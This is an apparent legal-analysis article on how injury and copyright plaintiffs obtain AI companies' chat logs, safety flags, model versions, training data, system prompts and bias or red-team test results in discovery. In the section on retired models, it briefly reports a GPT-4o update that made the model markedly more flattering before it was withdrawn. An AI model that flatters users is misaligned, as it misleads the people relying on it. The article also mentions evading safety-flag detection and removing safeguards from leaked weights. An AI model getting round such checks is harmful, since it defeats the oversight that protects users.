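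The publishers pointed out that Anthropic had produced five million exchanges in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a separate suit by music publishers. OpenAI answered in a letter of 14 November 2025 that Anthropic had volunteered them, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether a company must hand over a whole sample.

Judge Wang relied on three safeguards: sampling, which cut the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million; de-identification, which removed names and other identifying details; and the protective order already in force, which covered what remained. She also accepted that chats without any of the publishers' text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

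In its objection to Judge Stein, OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court had required more care with wiretapped phone calls. He said that case was different because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them lawfully. He also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. But he was reviewing Judge Wang's rulings only for clear error, and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another judge could therefore weigh the competing interests differently without contradicting him.

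De-identification is the weakest of the three safeguards. The version with 19 billion redactions was useless to the publishers, and restoring any detail to make the chats readable also makes it easier to recognise someone.

The reasoning on relevance and burden comes from Rule 26, so it should also apply in a federal injury case, though it does not bind other judges. In California's state courts, the state constitution protects privacy directly. Under *Williams v. Superior Court* (2017), a person objecting on privacy grounds must show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious threat to it, and the judge then weighs that against the need for the information. A stranger's conversation about suicide would probably meet the first part of that test more easily than the employees' contact details at issue in *Williams*.

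### One person's chats

A sample is of little use for finding out what happened to one user. The 20 million chats were drawn from tens of billions, so any particular chat had less than about a one in a thousand chance of being included. A family needs the complete, dated history because the harm may have built up over months. De-identification would also remove useful evidence, such as the user's age or the name of a friend ChatGPT could have directed him to.

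The privacy objection is much weaker here. If the user has died, the request usually comes from his family or estate, so the company can hardly refuse on the grounds that it is protecting his privacy from them. If the user is alive and has hurt someone else, he may object himself. The company may also invoke the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that generally bars communication services from giving the contents of messages to private litigants without the consent of a sender or recipient. Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled, partly because the company might count as the recipient.

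Samples of other users' chats still matter for proving that a product was defective or that its maker could have foreseen the harm. If a company argues that its chatbot almost always responds well to people in crisis, the plaintiff will want to check that claim against those chats. The New York rulings support this request because the company's own defence has made ordinary chats relevant. But these chats would be more sensitive than most, so a judge might let the plaintiff's expert read them only on the company's premises.

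### Safety flags and Doe v. OpenAI

A woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. She alleges that her former boyfriend became delusional through heavy use of ChatGPT, used it to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, and sent them to her family and colleagues. According to her *Complaint*, an automated safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down. OpenAI rejected his appeal, then reversed its decision the next day after a member of its safety team looked at the account, which held chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation".

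Doe had no access to the chat logs. She knew about the flag only because the man had blind-copied her on his emails with OpenAI. She also alleges that the "Mass Casualty Weapons" category appears in none of OpenAI's published policies or system cards. If so, a plaintiff cannot rely on public documents to learn which flags to ask for, and should request every automated classification of the account, whatever its name.

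The day after suing, Jane Doe asked for an emergency order blocking the man's account and for expedited discovery, which happens ahead of the normal timetable. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) sought his complete chat logs and account records, OpenAI's internal messages about the flag and the reinstatement, and its records of a formal abuse notice she had sent in November 2025. Her lawyers argued that she could not get this material any other way. OpenAI had replied that the notice was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says it took no action that she could see.

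On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The article mentions no order for the internal messages about the flag. Those messages are the best evidence of what OpenAI knew, and Doe may therefore have had to seek them through ordinary discovery.

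Judge Kahn's emergency order came from a trial court, so it sets no precedent. It also concerned a man who had just left custody, and a family suing over a past death cannot claim the same urgency. Still, the order gave OpenAI four days to produce one person's logs, while the publishers waited about a year and a half for a usable sample. Arguments about cost are weak when a case involves a single account.

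The same should be true of the flags on that account. A useful request would cover each flagged message's score and category, the time the software assigned them, the threshold then in force, and any notes by human reviewers. The company may object that revealing its thresholds would help people evade detection, but a protective order can usually address that concern. A request for other users' flags would be harder to win. If OpenAI argued that its reviewer had acted reasonably in reinstating the account, Doe would want to know how often reviewers reversed such flags and what those users did next. The judge would then have to consider sampling and de-identification again.

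### When a company has to stop deleting

Companies may delete records routinely until they have a duty to keep them. Federal courts generally hold that the duty begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. OpenAI relied on this test in a case against Elon Musk's companies, and the News Plaintiffs rely on it against OpenAI. Once the duty begins, a company must impose a litigation hold, which means telling the relevant staff to keep their records and turning off automatic deletion. The best-known statement of that obligation is in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment discrimination case involving lost emails.

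The date the duty to preserve evidence begins can determine whether chat logs still exist, because OpenAI normally erases a chat within about 30 days of the user deleting it. If a teenager deletes a conversation in March and the company first hears of his death in June, the chat will probably be gone and the company will have broken no rule. A letter from the family's lawyer clearly starts the duty for that account. A police inquiry, or an abuse notice as detailed as Doe's, may start it earlier. Families also have this duty, and parents who close a dead child's account may start the deletion of evidence they need.

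It is less clear whether dozens of pending suits oblige OpenAI to keep the chats of people who have not yet sued. Knowing generally that some users will sue is probably not enough to create that duty. A plaintiff could ask for a narrower order than the one in New York, covering only accounts that OpenAI's software has flagged for self-harm. But the company would then have to keep some of its users' most private conversations after those users had asked it to delete them.

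### Remedies for lost evidence

In federal court, Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic records. It applies only if a party had a duty to keep the information and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and neither side can restore or replace it. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For instance, the judge could let the plaintiff tell the jury about the deletion, or stop the company from using the surviving records.

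The severe remedies require a finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do the same, or decide the case against the party that destroyed them. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York confirmed that negligence does not meet this standard. People rarely put their intent to destroy evidence in writing, so plaintiffs usually have to argue it from the timing of the deletion, which records disappeared, or warnings that the company ignored.

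If a company deletes logs in breach of a preservation order, a judge can also punish it under Rule 37(b), without finding that it intended to deprive the other side of evidence, although wilfulness affects the penalty. The News Plaintiffs therefore argue first that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order of 13 May 2025. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs, to find that the logs contain substantial copying of their work, and to tell the jury about that finding. An injury plaintiff who expects logs to be deleted has good reason to seek a preservation order at the start.

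California's discovery statute lacks the federal intent requirement, though judges normally reserve the harshest sanctions for deliberate misconduct. The statute protects parties that lose data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a case about erased video of an alleged sexual assault at a school, a state appeals court held that this protection ends once a lawsuit is probable or likely, rather than a remote possibility. That case is closer to a chatbot case than the copyright rulings are, because it was an injury suit against an institution whose system had recorded over the evidence.

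European law will be stricter about failures to disclose evidence. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The claimant need not prove that the failure was intentional, but the company can rebut the presumption. Courts will have to decide whether the presumption also applies when the company deleted the evidence before anyone asked for it.

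### Deleted logs, vanishing messages and old prompts

The News Plaintiffs allege that since the Times sued, OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer chats into an unsearchable form, destroyed billions more, and deleted nearly all the logs of its API, the service through which other companies use its models. Deletions under a privacy policy that predated the lawsuit are weak evidence of intent. The publishers say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered how to comply with the May 2025 order and then did nothing because compliance was difficult. If that is true, it is much stronger evidence of intent. Authors in the same litigation plan a separate motion over deleted book data.

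The publishers say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample because it had deleted the ones first chosen. Another 731,402 were lost to a processing error. According to the publishers, the replacements skewed the sample by leaving too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online. If the deletions had been random, other random chats could have replaced them. But no other chat can replace a missing conversation from the night someone died, so a court would need a copy that the user had exported, captured in screenshots or sent to a friend.

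Lost safety flags are hard to replace even when the messages survive. The current detector may score the messages differently from the one in use at the time, and a new score lacks the original timestamp.

Staff messages may be unavailable because the apps used to send them delete them automatically. X Corp. and xAI sued OpenAI and Apple over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices, and in a February 2026 brief in that case, OpenAI accused xAI of destroying evidence by using such apps. A former xAI chief financial officer stated under oath that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, that Musk set his messages to disappear within a week, and that more sensitive subjects got shorter timers. This account should be treated with caution because the witness worked at xAI for only about four months and now works for OpenAI. OpenAI asked the court to ban disappearing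 messages for xAI's business and to appoint a neutral investigator.

Although this is an antitrust case, the duty to preserve messages does not depend on the type of claim. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a trade-secret case that OpenAI cites, a federal judge in California ended the case by ruling against the defendants, partly because their chief executive had moved staff to a disappearing-message app. A lab would face the same argument if its safety team used such an app to discuss a launch after a user's family had complained, and if the lab were OpenAI, the family could also quote OpenAI's own brief.

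System prompts are easier to keep, because engineers commonly store each version automatically. A company that let an old prompt disappear after a complaint would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve it. But companies often test several versions at once, so the plaintiff also needs a record of which version each user had. The plaintiff also needs a record of anything a memory feature added from earlier chats.

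### Retired models

Cen and colleagues warn that updating or retiring a model can make it impossible to examine the version responsible for the harm, and they list the retention of model versions as a recurring dispute in AI cases. The product name does not reliably identify that version. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly after its launch. In late April 2025 it released an update that made the model markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within days. An expert who tested a version of GPT-4o from the following month could miss the behaviour a user had encountered during those days.

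Further training changes a model's weights, which changes how likely it is to give any particular answer. The change can be large even when the name users see stays the same. For example, the October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model did far better than the August version on OpenAI's mental-health test. A demonstration of today's version therefore proves little about what a chatbot did two years ago, whether the company shows a jury that it refuses a dangerous request or a plaintiff shows that it gives a bad answer.

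Even with the right weights, an expert may not get the same reply, because chatbots usually generate text partly at random. The expert therefore has to repeat the conversation many times, with the original system prompt, settings and filters. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of runs, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that 50 independent runs will all be safe, so a short demonstration could easily miss the fault.

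Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research and the possible welfare of the models, not lawsuits, and the promise doesn't cover the prompts and filters used with the weights. OpenAI does not seem to have made a comparable public commitment. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, several families had already sued over that model, so OpenAI had a legal duty to keep the relevant versions whatever its general policy was. Storage is not a strong excuse for deleting a model, because even a very large model's weights probably take up no more than a few terabytes.

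The risk of losing evidence is greater when a smaller company has built its chatbot on another company's model. The model's developer may retire it on its own schedule, and if the developer is not a party to the lawsuit, it usually has no duty to keep anything until it receives a subpoena. The risk would also increase if Character.AI went bankrupt, because whoever bought its business might see no reason to store its old models.

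If the model version is gone, other records can partly replace it. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often substitute for another. Here the best substitutes would be transcripts of tests run on that version and a sample of users' chats from the same weeks. If those are missing too, and a federal judge finds that the company should have kept the model, the judge could bar the company from arguing that the lost version would normally have answered safely. This requires proof that the loss prejudiced the other side, but not proof of intent.

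## Can a court get training data, source code, system prompts or the model?

Chat logs and safety flags show what a chatbot told particular users. A plaintiff may also need the materials the company used to build the chatbot, to show why it gave those answers or how often it would give them again. Judges have let plaintiffs search training data and have ordered companies to hand over some fine-tuning data and design documents, but they have usually refused requests for source code. These rulings come from suits over copyright, competition, insurance and government decisions, and from criminal trials.

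### Training data

In 2024 the New York Times and the Daily News asked OpenAI which of their articles it had used to train its models. OpenAI offered to let the newspapers search the training data themselves instead of doing the search for them. They would have to use a computer OpenAI controlled and could not take the data away. Judge Wang called this a "sandbox". A sandbox inspection is an examination of data, code or a model on such terms.

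In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, the New York Times, the Daily News and OpenAI described the first weeks of the inspection of OpenAI's training data in a joint letter to the judge dated 1 November 2024. The data came to several hundred terabytes of text, which OpenAI considered far too much to copy. OpenAI instead set up a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) powerful enough to search the data, and installed hundreds of software tools on it. The two sides agreed the rules of the inspection only on 4 October, although OpenAI says it had made the data available in June on effectively the same terms. The newspapers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, which OpenAI blamed on badly formed searches that overwhelmed the file system. By 1 November the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days searching the data. They had found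 millions of the newspapers' works and did not know how many more there were.

The newspapers asked Judge Wang to make OpenAI identify which of their works it had used for each of eight families of models. OpenAI objected that the newspapers' formal requests for admissions covered nearly 20 million works and amounted to almost 500 million separate questions.

Two weeks later, on 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines, according to a letter from the Times' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The lawyers had "no reason to believe" the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to trace where their articles appeared in the training data. The searches had already taken more than 150 person-hours, according to Cen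 and colleagues. OpenAI denied losing any files and blamed a change that the newspapers had requested, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. By December the parties were arguing over whether OpenAI had deleted the evidence or only reformatted it, according to *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (Mealey's, 2024).

OpenAI then took on more of the searching. It searched the training data for web addresses belonging to the newspapers and for six-word sequences from each article. These searches can miss articles that someone paraphrased, quoted in short pieces or republished on another site. Cen and colleagues describe this arrangement as the court's solution in one place and as the parties' agreement in another.

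An injury plaintiff rarely has a particular text to search for, so matching six-word sequences would help less. But matching web addresses would work well. A family could list forums known to encourage suicide and ask the company how many pages from those forums it used in training. That request avoids most of the cost of a sandbox inspection, and the company can run the search without showing anyone the rest of its data.

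The company is also the party that knows how to search its own data. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal suit over a Michigan computer system that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, the state agency proposed to produce records by opening them one screen at a time, printing each page and scanning it. Lawyers for the system's contractors replied that a single database query would do. The judge held that whoever controls the data has the main duty to propose how to search it. That reasoning isn't specific to benefit fraud, so a family could use it against an AI company that offers only the slowest method.

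### Safety fine-tuning data

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. They asked for everything about Meta's efforts to stop Llama from reproducing copyrighted text. On 8 January 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Meta to produce the data it had used to fine-tune Llama for a safety category called "Intellectual Property".

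The parties disagreed about whether this data contained passages from the books, and a Meta engineer's testimony was ambiguous. Judge Hixson observed that the authors could not prove that it did, because they didn't have the data. He held that to get discovery, plaintiffs have to show that the search is worthwhile in view of the Rule 26 factors, not prove their case.

The judge refused to order fine-tuning data for Meta's other safety categories, which included "suicide and self-harm", because they had nothing to do with a request about copyright. He also refused to order the raw material from which Meta had made its fine-tuning sets, concluding that it was massive, of doubtful value and not proportional to the needs of the case. In its paper on Llama 2, Meta had described setting aside millions of examples from outside suppliers and collecting 27,540 better ones. Cen and colleagues object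 that Meta wrote that passage to explain a choice about quality, and that the judge based a finding about burden on it.

Judge Hixson ordered the data because it might contain further illegal copies, a reason that applies only to copyright. An injury plaintiff has a more direct argument for the self-harm set, because it helped shape the answers at issue. Meta named the category in its paper on Llama 3, so a lawyer can ask for it by name. Raw data would be harder to get. It could matter if staff had removed examples in which the model ended the conversation, but a judge would probably want some testimony or document suggesting that they had.

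The authors suing Meta also had trouble finding out what it kept. Meta's corporate representative testified that the company had found no evidence of what it had downloaded from one pirate library, but it then produced an employee's download logs in April 2025. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs learned of two internal catalogues, which recorded approvals of data sources, only because a document they had received contained a hyperlink. The court allowed further discovery in November 2025, five months after Meta had won on fair use, the main issue in the case. Injury plaintiffs who ask a company's representative about its collections of chats should therefore also ask about internal catalogues of datasets and tests.

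### Source code and design documents

Source code is the program text that engineers write. In older decision-making software, it contains the rules that produce the result. A chatbot's source code is less informative because its answers depend mainly on the weights, and the code that runs the weights is fairly standard. An injury plaintiff would have more use for the code around the model, such as filters, thresholds for safety flags and the logic that decides which model answers a message.

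In their antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI, X Corp. and xAI asked for OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have built xAI's chatbot, Grok, into the iPhone as well as ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request on 22 January 2026 (*X Corp. v. Apple Inc*, 2026). He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He wrote that the request would have been disproportionate even if the code had been relevant, because a party that wants such sensitive material must first show that it has tried to get the information elsewhere. OpenAI had already produced technical documents on the relevant software interfaces. It had also offered to agree either that neither side would rely on source code, or that source code would not be used to argue that integration was technically infeasible.

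Judge Ray's case involved competitors who could profit from reading OpenAI's code. A bereaved family could not profit that way, although its experts might also work for competitors. But the rule about trying less sensitive sources first does not depend on competition, and an AI company will probably cite it in an injury case. The family's lawyers would then need to show which documents they had read, whom they had questioned and what they still could not find out. OpenAI's offer is also worth copying. If a company agreed not to argue that a safer design was infeasible, the family might not need the code, and part of its design claim would be settled.

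Design documents are easier to get. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota case *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors when it denied patients care after a hospital stay. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works, its goals, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the names of the people who developed the program and the records of the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth must produce some documents from as far back as January 2017, more than two years before it says it began using the program, because a change in its practices could be evidence. Elkins declined to order production of the program's "data, rules, source code, and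 medical guidelines" because she found them irrelevant to the contract claims, the only ones left in the case.

Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In a product liability case the design is in dispute, so the program's rules would be much more relevant. The refusal is therefore a weak precedent against an injured plaintiff. The order for the AI Review Board's records is more useful, because those records are the closest thing in these rulings to a lab's launch-review memos.

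UnitedHealth had earlier tried to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Judge Elkins of the same court rejected that plan in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). An AI company could similarly ask to litigate causation first and to open its test records only if the family wins on that issue. That could keep the family from learning how the company tested its model. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a race discrimination suit over the handling of insurance claims, the judge limited the first stage to identifying State Farm's automated tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, but the plaintiffs still did not learn whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias.

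### The DNA-software cases

Courts have refused access to source code most consistently in criminal cases involving TrueAllele, the DNA-analysis program. Cen and colleagues counted 21 refusals and examine *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015) most closely. In that case, a California appeals court held that the defence could understand the program from patents and published articles, and judge its reliability from expert testimony and validation studies.

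The New Jersey judges in *State v. Pickett* noted that the program's maker or law enforcement agencies had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that its developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed articles. The version used in the case was also newer than every study the prosecution cited. The company had offered to show its code only under conditions that included handwritten notes, video surveillance and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The judges found that these terms made meaningful review impossible and required the code to be produced under a protective order.

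Courts also granted access in *Ellis*, a federal case, and *Watson*, a Virginia case. These rulings and the one in Pickett's case are all fairly recent. In all three cases, the defence cited errors in similar software, which for Pickett's lawyers was FST. An injury plaintiff could likewise cite a fault that outside researchers had found in another company's chatbot.

The reasoning in *Pickett* applies well to system cards, because a lab's own staff write them and may have tested a different version from the one the user had. *Chubbs* is less of a threat to families suing in California than it looks, because it is an unpublished decision, which lawyers there generally cannot cite, and it concerned the reliability of scientific evidence in a prosecution.

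### System prompts and weights

A search of rulings up to early December 2026 found no order that made a company produce a chatbot's system prompt or a language model's weights, and none that refused such a request. Rulings of either kind may exist, because discovery rulings are often poorly indexed and hard to find in long dockets. In the newest ruling found in an injury case, a federal judge ordered the release of records of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with ChatGPT, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

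System prompts should be among the easier records to get. They are short and cheap to produce, and in an injury case they are part of the product that the plaintiff says was defective. Secrecy is a weak objection because Anthropic has published system prompts for its own chatbot since 2024. In *Lokken*, Judge Elkins refused to compel nH Predict's "rules" because only contract claims remained. A company might cite that refusal, since a system prompt is also a set of rules, but the reason for it would not apply in an injury case.

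The closest precedent for obtaining a model's weights is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a suit by people with developmental disabilities whose care budgets Idaho had calculated with a statistical formula. The plaintiffs obtained the formula's training data and the weight it gave each variable. They also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, but the state had never run such tests. But the case is a poor guide to language models. A person can read a short formula and see which answer on a form lowered the budget, whereas a large model has billions of weights that mean nothing individually. The plaintiffs also had a constitutional right to challenge a government decision, which a chatbot's users don't have against a private company.

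### The circular demand and the seven kinds of access

A plaintiff caught in the Catch-22 has to justify a request for records without seeing them. This happened in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over hiring software. The plaintiffs asked for data used to evaluate a screening tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed to the company's fact sheet, which mentioned statistical tests of the tool for bias. The court accepted Workday's answer, according to Cen and colleagues. A careful request would therefore describe what a test does, whatever the company calls the test or the software.

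Judges do not always accept the circular argument. Judge Hixson rejected it in *Kadrey*, declining to make the plaintiffs prove what was in data they had never seen. Judge Ray came closer to accepting it in *X Corp.*, though he left the plaintiffs free to look for other evidence. Cen and colleagues found their cases through their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches, so, apart from the TrueAllele count, their work cannot show how often the argument succeeds.

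They list seven kinds of access that AI companies have and their opponents usually lack. Two of these are compute, which means processing power, and infrastructure, which means the software tools for running and analysing a model. One kind of access can often replace another, so the parties can negotiate over which kinds to provide. The table applies the list to a family suing over a chatbot.

| Kind of access | What the family usually has | What could replace fuller access |
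|---|---|---|
| Model | The current public version | Supervised queries to the version the user had |
| Data | Almost nothing | Searches that the company runs on request |
| Documentation | System cards and published rules | Depositions of the people who ran the tests |
| Logs | The user's own chats, if they survive | A de-identified sample of other chats |
| Expertise | The experts it can afford | A neutral expert |
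| Compute | Very little | Computing time that the company pays for |
| Infrastructure | Very little | The company's testing tools, in a sandbox |

Some of these replacements are better than others. A deposition is a poor replacement for a test transcript because the witness may remember the test badly or not at all. Even full access to the model cannot show what staff knew about it before launch.

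### A three-part test

Cen and colleagues also propose a test that judges could use to settle disputes over access. It has three steps:

1. The judge compares what each side has across the seven kinds of access. The request fails if the plaintiff can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. The judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes only if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
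3. The company may offer a substitute. It must be just as useful for proving the point and must not lower the ratio from the second step. A company that cannot accept any disclosure may instead let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion about the missing evidence.

The comparison in the second step is:

benefit of request ÷ risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline ÷ risk of baseline

Benefit means what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access without the company's help, and risk means what the company could lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is.

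Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot. His parents have the chats and claim that the chatbot's design was defective and that the company knew of the danger. The company answers that its chatbot nearly always directs people in crisis to help and that these chats were a rare failure.

At the first step, the parents can show that the chatbot failed once but not how often it fails, which the company could measure. The company's records cannot settle causation, however, so a judge who read this step literally might reject the whole request. Applying the step separately to each element of the claim would be more sensible.

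At the second step, the baseline for the design claim would be querying the version the parents' son used, with its system prompt and filters. For the claim about knowledge, they would need dated test results and the launch memo. Under this test, they should get at least that much unless the company can offer something equally good.

This test, though meant to improve access, can be stricter than existing law when the parents ask for more than the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the queries have a benefit of 10 and a risk of 1, so the baseline ratio is 10. Adding the self-harm fine-tuning data raises the total benefit to 15 and the total risk to 2. The ratio falls to 7.5, so the request fails, even though the data adds 5 units of benefit and only 1 of risk. Rule 26 would probably allow the request, because under that rule the judge asks whether the burden outweighs the likely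 benefit.

The ratio also creates strange incentives for the parents to argue that queries are dangerous and for the company to argue that they are safe. If the queries had a risk of 2, the baseline ratio would drop to 5, and the larger request, now 15 ÷ 3 = 5, would just pass.

Real judges would not have these numbers. Cen and colleagues allow any consistent unit of measurement, but only the company can estimate what a leak would cost it, and it has a reason to estimate high. Their definition of benefit is also hard to use. If a model is no longer available, the parents could recreate it only by training a similar one at enormous expense. That cost is the same whether they want to send the model 500 prompts or take a copy of it, so the result would depend almost entirely on a guess about leaks. Other records, such as a launch memo from 2024, could not be recreated at any cost. Cen and colleagues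 chose this measure because nobody can know in advance how much a record would help to prove a claim, but judges applying Rule 26 already make rough estimates of that.

The baseline is the most useful part of the proposal, and a judge could use it without the ratio. The judge would have to name the least access that could prove each element, and the company would have to provide that access or offer something equally good. No court appears to have adopted the test.

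### Queries instead of a copy of the weights

Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights to fail their second step in both of their worked examples, which involve a publisher and a rejected job applicant. This may not hurt an injury plaintiff much, because supervised queries would often produce better evidence. The company would load the preserved model on its own computer, with the system prompt, settings and filters that the user had. The plaintiff's expert would choose the prompts, and both sides would keep the answers. Rule 34 already allows this, because it lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information.

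The expert could replay the last part of the user's conversation 500 times and count the dangerous answers, then add two sentences about suicide to the system prompt and repeat the test. If the count fell from 40 to 2, the family would have evidence of a defect and of a cheap way to fix it. A judge worried about cost could order 50 runs first and see whether any produced a dangerous answer.

A copy of the weights would not include the system prompt, filters or memory feature. The expert would have to obtain those separately and rebuild the product around the model, using servers with many specialised chips. In a Houston suit over a program that rated teachers, an expert who saw part of the source code still could not reproduce the ratings, because each score depended on the data for all the other teachers. The company would also fight much harder against handing over a copy, since anyone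 who obtained it in a leak could run the model for free and remove its safeguards. A judge who followed *X Corp.* would first ask why queries were not enough.

Some questions do require access to the weights. For example, an expert who wants to show that the model internally registered a user's distress has to examine its calculations. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who see only a model's answers can miss faults that internal access would expose. But an expert can do this work on the company's computer, as the newspapers did when they searched OpenAI's training data.

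The main weakness of supervised queries is that the company controls the computer. Results can be lost, as the newspapers' search results were, and a demonstration would prove very little if the company picked the inputs. The court's order should therefore let the plaintiff choose the prompts, keep the company's lawyers from reading them until the expert has reported, and give both sides a copy of the results every day. The company should also have to prove that it loaded the right model. If it recorded the weights file's hash (a short code computed from the file that changes if any of the weights change) when it released the model, it could show that the loaded file has the same hash.

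The expert should expect to hand over the prompts eventually. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group suing Shell, to produce the prompts its expert had used to sort Shell's documents with GPT-4o. According to Mayer Brown (2026), he treated the prompts as part of the expert's methodology. The law firm Dechert believes this was the first such ruling by a federal court. The reasoning should apply at least as strongly when the AI model is the subject of the expert's report. An expert who ran 500 conversations and reported only the ten worst would probably have to disclose the other 490.

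## Can a lab shield its test results by involving lawyers?

Disputes over burden often end in a compromise, such as a sample or a supervised search, but a company that proves a record is covered by attorney-client privilege can withhold it, however much the plaintiff needs it. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco let the software company Workday withhold the data, code and results of its own bias tests because its lawyers had shaped them. AI labs could make the same claim about red-teaming and evaluations. The claim would probably succeed for some tests, but it is weaker for those that engineers use to decide whether a model is ready for release.

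### What privilege and work product cover

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court let a drug company withhold questionnaires that its managers filled in for its lawyers, who were investigating payments to foreign officials. But the Court also held that privilege covers the communication and not the facts in it. An engineer can therefore refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about a failed self-harm test, but she has to answer if the plaintiff's lawyer asks her under oath whether the model failed.

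Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke write in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that a plaintiff can question employees about a flaw even if the employees know of it only from a privileged report. That may be optimistic, because judges have disagreed about whether witnesses must disclose facts they learned only from a lawyer.

Work product is material that a party, its lawyers or its consultants prepare because they expect litigation. Under the federal rules, the other side can get the factual part if it shows that it has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship, but a lawyer's opinions and strategy have nearly absolute protection. A company usually waives attorney-client privilege by showing a document to any outsider, but it generally waives work-product protection only if it shows the document to an opponent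 or makes it likely that an opponent will see it.

Much of what a lab writes has both legal and business purposes, and most federal courts decide whether such a document is privileged by asking what its primary purpose was. The federal appeals court for California adopted that test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021), but left open whether legal advice must be the main purpose or only one of the main purposes. In California's state courts, the leading case is *D.I. Chadbourne v. Superior Court* (1964), which holds that when an employer requires a report from an employee for several reasons, the dominant one determines whether the report is privileged.

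California also makes privilege claims harder to check. A federal judge can read a disputed document in private before ruling, but under *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), a California judge generally can't order a party to reveal a document to decide whether attorney-client privilege covers it. The plaintiff has to challenge the claim using the company's list of withheld documents and testimony about who made them and why.

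### The bias tests in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued in February 2023, alleging that the software screened out applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge later dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, meaning that the software had worse results for some groups, regardless of intent. Workday's own tests for such differences were therefore obvious evidence to request.

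In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs wanted Workday's internal data and audit documents. Workday claimed attorney-client privilege, and argued that even the underlying data was work product because its lawyers had to curate it. In an order of 19 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler asked both sides for fuller arguments, but the plaintiffs never filed theirs. They moved to compel in April 2026, this time asking for the testing data, the code and the results.

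In an order filed on 29 May 2026, Judge Beeler rejected Workday's argument that the tests were irrelevant. She found that they had "probative value" even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact, according to Favro in *AI Governance*. But the judge also held that all three kinds of material were privileged.

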